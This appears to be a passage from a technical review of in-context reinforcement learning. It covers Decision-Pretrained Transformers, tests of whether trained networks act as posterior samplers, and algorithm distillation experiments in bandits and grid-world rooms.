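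### From one room to hundreds of tasks

Success in a 10 × 10 room is weak evidence of success on harder problems. In *XLand-100B*, Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2024) built a dataset of nearly 29,000 grid-world tasks with up to nine hidden rules each, such as two objects turning into a third when placed side by side. They focused on AD and DPT as the field's main methods and reported that common in-context methods struggled to generalise to new and diverse tasks.

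The largest test of DPT so far is more encouraging. In *Vintix II*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) trained one network with 928 million parameters on about 710 million interactions from 209 tasks. The tasks covered ten domains, including robot hands, simulated walking, driving, and heating and cooling in buildings. They kept another 46 tasks for testing.

These tasks have continuous actions, such as the force on each joint, so the network can't list a probability for every action. One option is to output a bell curve, but a bell curve has a single peak. If the best action is either a hard left or a hard right, the peak may fall between them, on an action that is wrong in both cases. Polubarov and colleagues used flow matching instead. In training, the program

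1. draws a random starting point x₀ and takes the labelled action a*,
2. picks a point on the straight line between them, x = (1 − t)x₀ + ta*, with t chosen at random from 0 to 1, and
3. trains the network to output the direction from start to label, a* − x₀, given x, t and the record.

To act, the program draws a new starting point and follows the network's directions until it reaches an action. Different starting points can lead to different actions, so this samples from the network's distribution over best actions, as a DPT should.

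Polubarov and colleagues scaled the scores on each task so that random behaviour gets 0% and the expert that supplied the labels gets 100%. They first gave the network up to 2,500 expert interactions from each new task. It scored 102% in driving, 100% in the ControlGym suite of control problems, 92% in heating and cooling, and 78% in managing energy for groups of buildings. Compared with Vintix, an earlier system that used AD, it scored 17% higher on two-handed manipulation, 4% higher on simulated walking and 63% higher on robot-arm tasks. On five of those robot-arm tasks, it also scored 8.2% higher than REGENT, which looks up similar expert demonstrations when it acts.

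This isn't a clean comparison of DPT with AD, because Vintix II also had more than three times as much training data as Vintix and a new way of producing actions. Either difference could account for some of the gain. Lee and colleagues' test on shared PPO data is much smaller but better isolates the effect of the training target.

When the network started from an empty record and had to explore, it matched the scores it got with expert prompts in eight of the ten domains, but scored lower on the robot-arm and two-handed tasks. When the robot-arm tasks were familiar and only the goal positions were new, it reached 85%, 3% better than REGENT with 100 expert episodes. On the training tasks, scores in most domains improved from one episode to the next. In four domains, however, the network was close to expert level from its first episode, so it had little left to explore. Polubarov and colleagues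 conclude that such models are good at exploitation but that their exploration in new tasks "remain[s] limited".

They also checked whether the network narrowed its choices as evidence came in. For a fixed situation, they sampled 100 actions with no record and then with records of 10, 100 and 500 expert interactions. The actions spread widely at first and then clustered more tightly. The theory predicts this pattern, but so does almost any account in which the network becomes more certain with more data. The theorem's conditions also don't hold here. The training records weren't compliant, because they came from experts with varying amounts of noise added to their actions, and the labels were the experts' actions, not known optimal actions. As in Dark Room, the theory doesn't cover the high scores on new tasks.

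### Training without optimal labels

Historical records from a hospital or a shop don't identify the best action, so several recent methods use something easier to obtain in place of the optimal-action label.

In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025) train the network to imitate the recorded actions, but give better actions more weight. They first train two other transformers to estimate each action's advantage, which is how much more reward it leads to than the recorded policy's usual behaviour in the same state. They then weight each action in the loss by exp(Â/η), where Â is its estimated advantage. They set η to 1, so an action with an estimated advantage of 1 counts about 2.7 times as much as one with an estimated advantage of 0.

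On linear bandits with 20 arms and 10 features, the Decision Importance Transformer (DIT) had lower online regret than UCB and Thompson sampling, and slightly higher regret than a DPT trained on optimal labels. In Dark Room, it started behind DPT and AD but overtook both within 40 episodes. A version without the weights did poorly. On a robot-arm task and a simulated running robot, DIT beat AD but not always DPT, with a wider gap on the robot arm.

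At each step, the policy that gathered DIT's Dark Room data took the optimal action with a fixed probability and otherwise moved at random. The probability was set so that average reward stayed below 30% of the optimum. The data therefore included some expert actions, although they weren't labeled as optimal. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that purely random data would probably not be enough. This mixed data is also not compliant, which may have put the DPT that DIT outperformed at a disadvantage.

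The theory behind DIT guarantees less than Theorem 1 does. It shows that, under certain conditions, the ideal weighted policy gets more reward than the policy that generated the data. It doesn't show that the network is a posterior sampler, so the network's low regret in bandits goes beyond what the theory establishes.

Preferences are another substitute. In *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice*, Dong and colleagues replaced the rewards in the records with comparisons, such as "action A was better than action B here". They still trained one network on optimal labels. They trained another, ICPO, only to make the preferred action more likely and, with a smaller weight, the rejected action less likely.

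In Dark Room, an ordinary DPT with rewards and optimal labels did best overall, but both preference-trained networks matched it when the records were high-quality. ICPO consistently beat DPT on a robot-arm task. The task became harder when the comparisons covered whole episodes instead of single actions. The best method in that setting first learned a reward function from the comparisons, then trained a DIT on it.

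The single-action experiments still relied on a privileged labeller, though less obviously. The program that generated the comparisons favoured whichever action had the higher value under the optimal policy, so every comparison gave some information about the right answer. DPT's theory suggests that a network can infer a task from any informative record, including one made of comparisons, but it doesn't predict that ICPO would beat a network trained with optimal labels. These tests also supplied finished records, so they didn't test exploration.

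Lin, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Data to Strong Policy*, replace the training target. Their network uses the full record to estimate each action's total future reward, known as its Q-value. The target for each recorded action is the reward it produced plus the network's own estimate for the best next action. When the network runs, the program takes the action with the highest estimate, without sampling.

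On linear bandits with ten arms and five features, the network did better than one that imitated the recorded actions, both when those actions were random and when they came from LinUCB. This is not a comparison with DPT, because the imitating network had no optimal labels. In Dark Room, Lin and colleagues tested which parts of the method mattered, using average reward over 300 episodes:

| Version | Trained on random data | Trained on expert data |
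|---|---|---|
| Full method | 14.46 | 18.29 |
| Observed returns replace the network's own estimates | 9.33 | 13.77 |
| No record as input | 0.38 | 0.34 |

The last row shows that nearly all of the reward depends on learning from the record. The other differences are less certain, because the reported margins of error reflect variation between episodes, not between training runs. These numbers aren't comparable with DPT's 61.5, because this network started with an empty record and DPT had 100 recorded steps to use. Lin and colleagues found that their network still overestimated some actions that the data didn't cover.

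Although this network never samples, it could in principle explore better than a DPT. It takes the whole record as input and is trained to predict all the reward still to come. With exact estimates and compliant data that cover every relevant action, its highest-valued action would be the Bayes-optimal one. In the earlier three-arm example, such a network would pull arm C first. Lin and colleagues' guarantees don't establish that training produces such a network, and their bandits weren't designed to include an arm like C.

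## Do trained networks really sample from a posterior?

Calling a DPT a posterior sampler can mean any of three things.

- The network that minimises the training loss is a posterior sampler. Theorem 1 proves this under its assumptions.
- A trained network earns about as much reward as a posterior sampler. Experiments support this for bandits similar to the training ones.
- A trained network gives every action the same probability that a posterior sampler would, whatever the record.

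A network's reward is weak evidence that its action probabilities match those of posterior sampling. Suppose two arms give average rewards of 0.50 and 0.51. If one network splits its pulls evenly and another pulls the worse arm 90% of the time, their regret differs by only 0.004 per round.

### How close training should get to the ideal

Theorem 1 assumes that the network fits its training distribution exactly. *Transformers as Decision Makers* replaces this assumption with a bound on the error. Its analysis covers any method in which one algorithm gathers the records and a labeller supplies the actions to predict. The labeller may know the task, but the network receives only the history so far, so at best it learns the labeller's average behaviour given that history.

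For a DPT, this average is Thompson sampling. In algorithm distillation, the label is the data-collecting algorithm's own next action, so the average is that algorithm. The analysis also covers a labeller who doesn't know the task and guesses the best action from the finished record. The network then learns approximately Thompson sampling if the guesses are distributed like the posterior. A labeller who always names the arm most likely to be best doesn't meet this condition unless the record leaves little doubt about which arm that is.

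Over T rounds, with rewards between −1 and 1, the difference in expected total reward between the trained network and this ideal is at most

c · T² · √R · [√(log(N·T/δ) / n) + √ε].

Here n is the number of training records, c is a constant, N measures how many meaningfully different algorithms the architecture can express, and ε measures how far the best of them is from the ideal. The bound holds with probability 1 − δ.

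R, the distribution ratio, measures how much the ideal algorithm differs from the one that gathered the data. Each action in a run has a ratio, the probability that the ideal algorithm gives it divided by the probability that the data-collecting algorithm gives it. R is the product of these ratios over the run, averaged over runs of the ideal algorithm. In algorithm distillation, the two algorithms are the same and R is 1. If a DPT's data come from pulling five arms uniformly at random, each pull after Thompson sampling has settled on an arm multiplies the product by nearly 5, and ten such pulls multiply it by nearly 10 million.

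The ratio matters because a network that runs online gathers its own data. When five arms are pulled uniformly at random, only about one record in two million starts with ten pulls of the same arm. A network that quickly finds a good arm often produces such records. If it responds to them badly, the training loss hardly changes, but the regret might change a lot. For records from the data-collecting algorithm, the corresponding bound on the error in the network's probabilities doesn't contain R.

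The bound is too loose to certify any particular network. With 200 rounds and 100,000 training records, T²/√n is already about 126, and the remaining factors raise the bound well above 200, the most reward a run can earn. The bound is more useful for showing what the error depends on. The paper tested this by training networks on five-armed bandits that give a reward of 1 or 0, with best-action labels and records from a mixture of Thompson sampling and uniformly random pulls. Regret rose as the share of Thompson sampling fell. But a network trained only on random pulls did about as well as Thompson sampling for about the first 30 rounds, which is better than the theory predicts.

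In another of the paper's experiments on these bandits, half the records came from each source. The network's regret matched Thompson sampling's, and UCB's was lower than both. This match is more informative than the one in Lee and colleagues' Gaussian bandits, where Thompson sampling and UCB had similar regret, so a network that matched one would almost certainly match the other.

The paper also proves that a transformer can approximate Thompson sampling in linear bandits, using a number of layers that grows roughly as √T. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that gradient descent finds them. The statistical guarantee covers only the pretraining distribution, and in early experiments the trained networks did poorly when the reward distribution changed or the runs were longer than in training.

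### Training on the network's own records

One remedy is to train the network on the kind of record it will produce. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Training and Generalization of Pretrained Transformer for Sequential Decision Making*, begin training on records from a preset algorithm. Later, two-thirds of each new batch comes from the current version of the network, still with optimal-action labels. The ideal minimiser is the same for both kinds of record, so the change affects only which records the network trains on. This improved training, but the method needs a simulator that can label any record the network produces.

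Wang and colleagues also show that the ideal depends on the loss function. With log loss and a finite set of actions, it is posterior sampling. With squared error and continuous actions, such as prices, it is the average of the best actions over the posterior. They construct tasks in which this averaging rule explores so little that its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. (Their trained networks didn't have this problem, possibly because random errors in the network's output served as exploration.)

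Over runs of 100 rounds, their networks had less regret than standard algorithms, including in bandits with 20 arms. Part of the advantage came from pretraining, since the standard algorithms started without knowledge of the task distribution. But the networks were also greedier, and in some settings they outperformed the ideal minimiser, which can explore too much when few rounds remain. A network that beats an exact posterior sampler with the right prior is not a copy of it, so very good performance can count against the claim about probabilities.

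The amount of training data matters too. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) compares a network trained on best actions, as a DPT is, with one trained to predict rewards. The second performs Thompson sampling by generating the rewards it hasn't seen and choosing the action that then looks best. With 2,500 actions in the pretraining data, the two did about equally well. With far fewer, the network trained on best actions did much worse. The paper suggests this is because a best-action label only identifies the better action, whereas rewards also show how much better it is.

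### Two conditions that a posterior sampler must meet

Chen and colleagues tested the claim about probabilities more directly. Their behavioural definition of a posterior sampler requires some prior over tasks, and some fixed rule K for acting in each task, such that for every record

M(a | record) = the sum over tasks of P(task | record) × K(a | task).

If K always takes the best action, the definition describes Thompson sampling. Other choices of K cover networks that imitate imperfect policies. Because the definition allows any prior and any K, a network that fails it is not a Thompson sampler under any prior. Two conditions follow from the definition.

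**Sufficient-statistic invariance.** A sufficient statistic is a summary of the record that contains everything relevant to the posterior. A posterior sampler must give each action the same probability after any two records with the same summary. In the two-task example, the probability of task 1 starts at 0.5. If A fails and then succeeds, it falls to 0.2 and returns to 0.5. If A succeeds and then fails, it rises to 0.8 and returns to 0.5. The order makes no difference because the number of pulls and the total payout of each arm are a sufficient statistic. They are also sufficient for Gaussian payouts when the noise level is known, so payouts of 0.4 and 0.6 from an arm have the same effect as 0.1 and 0.9.

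A quantity is a martingale if its expected future value equals its present value. A posterior has this property because someone with consistent beliefs can't expect new evidence to raise or lower them on average. In the two-task example, one failed pull of A leaves the probability of A at 0.2. A second pull of A moves it to 0.5 if it succeeds, which has probability 0.32, or to about 0.06 if it fails. The average is 0.32 × 0.5 + 0.68 × 0.06, which is 0.2 again. Pulling B gives the same average.

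### The tests and their results

To test invariance, Chen and colleagues sampled 5,000 new bandits, each with a record, and altered the records in ways that preserve the sufficient statistic. One alteration sorts each record from lowest payout to highest. The other replaces each arm's payouts with their average plus random noise, adjusted to keep the total the same. This second alteration makes sense only when payouts can take any value. They tested whether the average change in the network's action probabilities was zero, using five-armed Gaussian and Bernoulli bandits (Bernoulli payouts are 1 or 0) and ten-armed linear bandits. The records varied in length and came from either another algorithm or the network itself.

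The martingale test needs a network that can generate the rest of a run, including the rewards. A DPT predicts only actions, so the test used two variants that also predict rewards. DPT′ learns to predict the optimal action and its reward. GDPT learns to predict the next action and reward in runs of Thompson sampling, which makes it closer to algorithm distillation. For each starting record, the network generated 5,000 continuations, and the test checked whether its action probabilities after the continuations, averaged over all 5,000, equalled those at the start.

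Tests that rejected the condition at the 5% level:

| Network | Sufficient-statistic invariance | Martingale property |
|---|---|---|
| DPT | 56 of 56 | Not testable |
| DPT′ | 56 of 56 | 80 of 80 |
| GDPT | 56 of 56 | 78 of 80 |

Both exceptions, with p-values of 0.099 and 0.094, were in Bernoulli bandits where GDPT had gathered the starting record itself. Failing to reject doesn't show that the property holds, but several other p-values in that group were between 0.01 and 0.05, so any deviation there was probably small.

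A transformer normally receives information about each item's position in its input, which could explain why order affects its output. To check whether sensitivity to order was the main problem, Chen and colleagues built versions of DPT and DPT′ whose output can't depend on order. They removed the position information, let every item in the record interact with every other, and averaged the results. In Gaussian bandits, sorting then made no difference, as the design guarantees. The networks still failed every reward-replacement test, and DPT′ still failed every martingale test. Chen and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to order is not the main reason for the violations.

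### How large are the deviations?

Some of the p-values are below 10⁻³⁰⁰, but a p-value depends on both the size of an effect and the amount of data. For a given effect, the test statistic grows in proportion to the number of bandits, so we can divide that number out to estimate the size of the effect. For DPT in Gaussian bandits, sorting 50-pull records from another algorithm gave a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻¹¹², which corresponds to an average shift of about 0.32 standard deviations in the combination of arms where the shift is clearest. With 50 bandits instead of 5,000, the same shift would give a p-value of around 0.26. Across all the DPT tests, the shifts range from about 0.08 standard deviations to more than 0.5.

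Those standard deviations measure how much the change in probabilities varies across bandits. If altering a record usually moves an arm's probability by about 0.01, a shift of 0.32 standard deviations is about 0.003. The tests therefore show a deviation, but not that it matters in practice.

Chen and colleagues also compared the networks with Thompson sampling directly, using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of action probabilities. A distance of 0.1 means the two can be made to choose the same action 90% of the time. In Gaussian bandits, GDPT's regret closely followed Thompson sampling's online and offline, and DPT′ came close offline. However, their offline distances from Thompson sampling remained above zero. The original DPT also showed a gap. A positive distance shows that a network differs from that particular Thompson sampler,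 perhaps because of a different prior, but doesn't by itself show that the difference is large.

Small deviations from exact inference can have little effect on predictions. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to predict coin flips and found that even the least favourable order of the flips increased prediction loss by less than 0.01 bits per flip.

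### What the tests assume

The invariance tests are valid only if the network treats payouts as independent draws from a distribution of a known form. A Bayesian who believed the arms could change over time would give recent payouts more weight, and one who was unsure of the noise level would take the spread of the payouts into account. Either would fail the tests despite updating correctly on their own assumptions. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this condition for DPT. An exact DPT would meet it, because the arms never change in training and the noise level is always the same. The rejections therefore show that the trained networks are not exact DPTs.

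The altered records are also unlike anything in training. A random record of several hundred payouts is almost never sorted. In the Gaussian and linear bandits, payouts normally vary around an arm's average with a standard deviation of 0.3, but the replacement noise has a standard deviation of nearly 0.6. An exact posterior sampler would ignore the extra scatter, but a real network that was never trained on it could fail this test and still be accurate on ordinary records.

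The Gaussian and Bernoulli tests have a further limitation, because the arms in these bandits are interchangeable. Imagine a network that relies far too heavily on the latest payouts but treats all five arms alike. Sorting would change many of its choices, but over thousands of bandits it would still choose each arm a fifth of the time, both before and after. The average change would be zero and the network would pass. To fail, a network has to treat the arms unequally, for instance by favouring arm 3 more often when records are sorted. That is a real departure from the correct posterior, but it says little about how well the network weighs evidence. (Arms in the linear bandits have fixed features that distinguish them, so this problem doesn't arise there.)

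The martingale results for DPT′ are harder to interpret, because even an exact DPT′ would fail the test. In the two-task example, suppose A has failed once, so the network gives A a probability of 0.2. If the program draws A, the network should generate a success with probability 0.32. But its training labels include A's payout only when A is the best arm, so it generates a success with probability 0.8. For the same reason, it generates a success for B with probability 0.6 instead of 0.56. After one simulated pull, the average probability of A is about 0.24, or 0.22 if the reward prediction ignores which arm the program drew, when it should still be 0.2. The network's action probabilities are exactly right for every record, but it fails the test because it generates successes too often. The martingale property holds only when the simulated rewards come from the same model of the world as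 the posterior.

GDPT avoids this problem because it learns from the rewards that followed each action. To pass the test, its reward prediction must still depend on the arm drawn and have the right shape. Chen and colleagues gave it a Gaussian reward output, but the correct prediction averages over many possible tasks, so it usually isn't exactly Gaussian. With 5,000 continuations, the test may detect even this small error.

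These problems weaken the conclusion about order. After the change of architecture, the only remaining failures were on the reward-replacement test, which used unfamiliar noise, and on the martingale test of DPT′. Neither failure is good evidence that the networks would misjudge ordinary records once order no longer affected their predictions.

### What good performance is evidence of

If a network matches Thompson sampling's regret, we can rule out some algorithms it might have learned, such as one that ignores past results or one that usually gets stuck on a bad arm. Low regret across many new bandits therefore shows that the network learns from its results and, where a greedy algorithm would do badly, that it explores enough.

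But many algorithms pass that test, including UCB, which never chooses at random. Regret also depends only on the records that a network's own choices produce. Two networks could earn the same reward in every bandit yet respond differently to a record that neither would generate.

Looking inside the network can provide stronger evidence. In *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, Liang and Lai (2026) studied a single simplified transformer layer that takes in a record and outputs revised estimates of each action's value. They worked out which weights would make the layer carry out SARSA, a standard rule for revising such estimates, and proved that training converges to such weights if it starts close enough. The trained networks' weights had the predicted structure, and their outputs closely matched SARSA's on new tasks.

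This is much stronger evidence of which algorithm the network learned than a reward curve would be. The problem was also easier, because Liang and Lai used SARSA's updates as the training target and so knew which algorithm to look for. A DPT is trained to predict an optimal action, and its layers are more complex. To find posterior sampling in its weights, researchers would first have to work out how such a network could compute a posterior.

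## Algorithm distillation: imitating an algorithm as it learns

Algorithm distillation (AD) takes its training targets from the actions of a reinforcement-learning algorithm as it learns, including those it took before it had learned anything about the task. Unlike a DPT's targets, these contain exploration and improvement, so it isn't surprising that a good copy explores. It is harder to explain why the copies learned new tasks with far less experience than the algorithms they imitated.

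### Learning histories as training data

*In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, by Laskin, Wang and colleagues at DeepMind, sets out the procedure.

1. Choose many tasks from one family and run a source algorithm on each, from scratch, until it has learned the task.
2. Save the complete learning history of each run, meaning every observation, action and reward in order.
3. Cut the histories into stretches that span several episodes, and train a transformer to predict every action in a stretch from what came before it.
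4. Freeze the weights and run the network in a new task, as with a DPT online. When the record is full, the oldest steps drop out.

For a history of T steps, the loss is

Loss = −log M(a₁ | h₁) − log M(a₂ | h₂) − … − log M(a_T | h_T),

where aₜ is the action that the source algorithm took at step t, and hₜ is the record up to that point, including the current observation. Training adds up this loss over all the histories.

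The label in AD's loss changes from step to step, unlike the label in a DPT's loss. If the source algorithm is UCB on a ten-armed bandit, it begins by pulling each arm once. Nine of those ten actions are not the best one, and AD trains the network to reproduce all ten.

Most of the source algorithms in the paper are neural networks that learn by gradient descent. They store what they learn in their weights, which the history doesn't include, so the transformer has to infer the source's current skill from its recorded behaviour to predict the next action. A single episode shows little of the source's progress, because the source hardly improves within it. Laskin and colleagues varied the length of the history and found that near-optimal learning required two to four episodes. Learning first appeared at about one episode, probably because a history of that length still holds most of the previous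 episode when a new one begins.

### Bandits, dark rooms and a water maze

The simplest experiment used ten-armed bandits with 100 pulls, and UCB as the source algorithm. 95% of the time, the rewards favoured odd-numbered arms in training and even-numbered arms at test. AD still learned nearly as well as UCB, but RL², which had done well on bandits like those in training, did not.

The difference makes sense given the two training targets. A network trained for reward, as in RL², should learn to try odd arms first. UCB doesn't use the arms' numbers, so a network that copies it faithfully has no such preference to unlearn.

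The other environments hide a goal that the agent can find only by reaching it.

| Environment | What differs between tasks | Source algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Dark Room, 9 × 9 squares | The goal square (81 possibilities) | A3C with 100 actors |
| Key-to-Door, 9 × 9 squares | The squares of an invisible key and an invisible door (6,561 possibilities) | A3C with 100 actors |
| Watermaze, a 3D arena seen through a camera | The position of a hidden platform, anywhere in the arena | DQN with 16 actors |

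A3C and DQN are standard reinforcement-learning algorithms. The actors are copies of the agent that gather experience in parallel for one shared set of weights. Laskin and colleagues collected 2,000 learning histories for the two grid environments and 4,000 for Watermaze. They also made a harder Dark Room with 17 × 17 squares, where the agent gets a reward only the first time it reaches the goal.

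AD learned in context in all of these environments. In the grid rooms it matched the final performance of RL², which had trained for a billion steps, and in Watermaze it came within 13% of RL². The source algorithms finished slightly higher, but they produce a separate set of weights for every task.

In Key-to-Door, training covered fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 tasks, so most test tasks were new. Networks trained on 1, 9 or 18 different tasks learned nothing in context on new ones, those trained on 37 to 151 learned a little, and those trained on 1,212 or 2,424 did best.

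### The same network trained only on experts

As a control, Laskin and colleagues trained the same transformer on equally long records of expert trajectories instead of learning histories. They call this expert distillation. In Watermaze and both Dark Rooms, the transformer's performance stayed flat or got worse over successive episodes. It improved slightly in Key-to-Door, where the agent starts each episode on a random square and so sometimes begins beside the key.

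This failure is consistent with the DPT results, even though an expert's actions are also best actions, because the training records differ. A DPT's records include random and failed attempts, paired with the action that would have been right. An expert's record contains no failed search, and nearly every episode ends in a reward, so the network can't learn from it that a missing reward means it should look elsewhere. At test, the network has to search without being given the goal's location, which its training data never showed.

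Learning histories do contain failed searches and what the source did next. The control therefore shows that long records are not enough and that the training data must include behaviour from before the agent knew the answer. It doesn't show that this behaviour has to come from a learning algorithm.

### Why the copy learned faster than its source

Suppose A3C masters a room after each of its 100 actors has played 50 episodes, for a total of 5,000. Laskin and colleagues saved each actor's history separately, so in each history a beginner becomes an expert within 50 episodes. A network that reproduced one of these histories perfectly would need a hundredth of the experience A3C used.

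They got a similar effect with a single actor by leaving out episodes. They ran A3C for 2,000 episodes on each of 2,048 Key-to-Door tasks and kept every tenth episode, so each training history covered the whole course of learning in 200 episodes. The network trained on these histories learned much faster than A3C.

In both cases, the training target already included the speed-up. A network that perfectly imitated the shortened histories would learn ten times as fast as A3C, so only a larger gain would need another explanation. Most of the apparent mismatch is therefore between the source algorithm and the prepared data, and the algorithm that the network learned may match that data fully.

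Preparation is only part of the explanation. Between one kept episode and the next, A3C trained on nine episodes that are left out of the network's training data. The network has to make the same progress without them, so it must learn more from each episode than A3C did. This is possible in Key-to-Door because finding the key once reveals its location, whereas A3C needs many rewarded episodes before its weights change enough for it to reach the key reliably.

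The trick wouldn't work where information is scarce. Suppose two arms have mean rewards of 0.5 and 0.6, each with a standard deviation of 0.3. The expected gap between their sample averages reaches twice its standard error only after about 72 pulls of each arm. A network couldn't reliably tell the arms apart after seven pulls of each, however the histories were prepared.

Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, derive what an exact copy would do:

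M(a | record) = the sum over tasks of P(task | record) × P(source takes a | record, task).

Calling this posterior sampling is only partly right. If the record contains everything the source has observed, the source's next action depends on the task only through the record. The last factor in the sum is then the same for every task, so the sum reduces to the source's own rule.

The tasks matter in this formula only when the source knew something that the record leaves out, such as what happened in the nine skipped episodes or to the other 99 actors. In that case, the source acts as a partly privileged labeller. The more episodes one skips, the more its actions resemble a DPT's labels, because they increasingly come from an agent that has already learned the task. (The recorded actions also reflect the hidden results, so unlike a DPT's ideal data they are not compliant.)

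In *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba*, Beaussant and Mounsif (2025) tune how many episodes to skip, keeping between one in four and one in ten. They say that skipping too many makes in-context learning unstable, while skipping too few makes training take more compute and can make the copy learn more slowly.

### A simple rule that would be enough

An agent could earn rising reward in Dark Room without a general learning algorithm. It would only need to go back to where a reward came from if the record contains one, and wander otherwise.

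The rule works because the tasks are so alike. The room, the actions and the starting square never change, and within a task the goal never moves. Counting each of the 81 goal squares as a separate task overstates the variety, since an agent that has found the reward once knows everything that distinguishes its task from the other 80. It doesn't have to estimate values, weigh exploration against exploitation, or plan anything beyond a walk to a known square. In Key-to-Door it has to remember two squares, and in Watermaze one spot.

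The same rule would explain most of the other findings. The record has to span more than one episode because it must still contain the last reward when a new episode begins. Expert distillation fails because a network trained only on successful episodes may never learn to react when no reward comes, and can keep heading for the same square. The copy beats A3C because it needs only one reward to remember a location, while gradient descent needs many. A few additions to the rule would explain the rest, such as searching a different area after an episode without reward, or performing poorly when the record shows poor performance.

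The tasks also suit short records, because one successful episode is enough to infer perfect play. In a large environment with random outcomes, a learner would have to average over many episodes, and the early ones would drop out of the record before it had seen enough.

Later experiments strengthen this objection by removing the learning algorithm. In *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation*, Zisman, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) made artificial histories with a program that was given the goal's location. The program starts by moving entirely at random, and the share of random moves gradually shrinks until the program walks straight to the goal. No learning takes place in these histories, but networks trained on them still improved in context and found new goals in Dark Room and Key-to-Door.

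The copies could outperform their data. In one version, Zisman and colleagues stopped reducing the noise early, so the best behaviour in the Dark Room data earned 6.36 per episode, about 40% of the optimum. The network reached 14.08, close to 90%. An exact copy that sampled its actions would have kept the leftover noise and stayed near 6.36. One plausible explanation is that the random moves were spread over all five actions while the program's deliberate moves were consistent, so any tendency in the network to favour the most likely action would filter out much of the noise.

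In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) came even closer to the simple rule. They wrote a teacher by hand for a 13 × 13 Dark Room with 50 hidden obstacles, where hitting an obstacle incurs a cost. The teacher tries moves it hasn't tried before, more readily when more of its cost budget is left. After the first reward, it takes the shortest path to the goal that it knows to be free of cost. They trained a network on the teacher's histories, with goals clustered around the centre, then tested it on 32 new goals, mostly near the edges. Over 50 episodes, the network's reward rose and its costs fell.

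So a reward curve can rise because the model is copying "search, then return". Kwon and colleagues remark that their version of AD "can only learn the behavior its histories show", and this teacher's histories contain little besides this pattern.

*Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports one contrary result. It compared real learning histories with noise-made ones in a similar room with obstacles. The network trained on noise-made histories failed to generalise to unfamiliar layouts, which the paper attributes to the lack of true learning dynamics. The hand-written teacher's success makes this explanation less convincing, because its histories don't come from a learning algorithm either. A more likely reason is that the teacher searches systematically and the noisy program never does, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

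### Where the simple rule falls short

Returning to any arm that has given a reward is a poor strategy when every arm gives some reward. Ma and colleagues used bandits with the same range of rewards and the same noise as Lee and colleagues' five-armed ones, so a mediocre arm would often give a high reward on a single pull. AD still had about the same regret as its source, UCB, so it must combine the results of many pulls in some way rather than simply follow that strategy. Matching regret doesn't show that the network calculates UCB's margins.

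The results on bandits with switched arms also show that the network wasn't relying on a fixed list of good arms. Training did include some bandits that favoured even arms, but so few that a network which had mainly learned "pull odd arms" should have done badly on this test. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that AD can learn a fairly general rule for bandits.

The best evidence from Dark Room comes from partial demonstrations. Laskin and colleagues filled the network's context with episodes from different stages of A3C's learning, from nearly random to nearly expert, and let the network continue from there. Expert distillation stayed at about the level of the demonstration. AD kept improving from every demonstration until its own performance was nearly optimal, and it got there faster when the demonstration was better.

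The basic rule doesn't predict this gradual improvement, because a network following it would play optimally as soon as the record contained a reward, however clumsy the demonstration. The improvement suggests that the network estimates how far the learning has progressed and acts slightly better than that, as its training target requires. But a network following a rule that includes "act clumsily when the record looks clumsy" would also improve gradually, so the experiment is evidence against only the simplest version of the objection.

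### Longer records and more varied tasks

The worry about short records was justified, at least for the original method. Ma and colleagues interrupted each bandit task halfway through with 50 meaningless steps that gave no reward. An AD network with a short record lost the earlier pulls and had to explore again.

A longer record fixed this, but a network with a longer record did much worse when the interruption lasted 100 or 200 steps, lengths that weren't in its training data. Ma and colleagues' alternative uses a second transformer, which compresses older history into a fixed number of vectors and updates them each time the record fills up. This version matched UCB at every length of interruption. It also outperformed AD in the grid rooms, and in most environments it cut the computation per action by more than 80%.

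Beaussant and Mounsif used Mamba, a type of network whose computation grows in proportion to the length of the record rather than its square. They tested it on simulated robots, each with an unknown target such as a running speed or direction. For a two-legged runner that had to match an unknown speed, the network learned effectively only when the record held the entire shortened history. The rule for Dark Room doesn't apply directly here, since there is no place to return to. Still, the runner's tasks differ only in one hidden speed, so this is a modest step towards generality.

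The largest test of AD is more discouraging. *Vintix* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2025) trained a 300-million-parameter network on noise-made histories from 87 tasks in four domains, without labels identifying the task. Starting from an empty record, the network improved over successive episodes until it came close to the experts that had supplied the data. When gravity or viscosity was changed in the simulated walking tasks, it still nearly reached expert level but needed more episodes. It could not yet handle significantly new tasks.

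A general learning algorithm should have made at least some progress on those tasks. This pattern fits better with a network that identifies which familiar task it faces and then refines its behaviour. Polubarov and colleagues later cited AD's limited generalisation to unseen tasks when they turned to DPT for Vintix II.

Vintix isn't an entirely fair test of AD, because its training data contained no real learning histories. Vintix also learned by minimising squared error, as did Beaussant and Mounsif's networks, so they all learned to output an average action. Random exploration largely cancels out in that average, so the networks can only copy exploration that follows a pattern.

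### A test that would separate the two readings

A general learning algorithm and a rule for finding one hidden square would produce the same reward curves in Dark Room, so more curves from that task can't show which one AD learned. A better test would be to train a network on Dark Room alone and then run it in Key-to-Door, with the same grid, actions, starting square and episode length. An agent following the simple rule would go to the key, collect one unit of reward and wait there for more, and it would do the same in every later episode. A general learner would discover that moving on after finding the key can earn a second unit, and would approach a score of 2. The experimenters should also run the source algorithm on the same tasks to check that they are learnable in the time allowed.

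A score near 2 would be strong evidence of a general algorithm, but a score near 1 would be weaker evidence against one, because training never determined what the network should do when its record shows that the reward at a known square has stopped. The network might have learned an algorithm that works only when rewards behave as they did in training.

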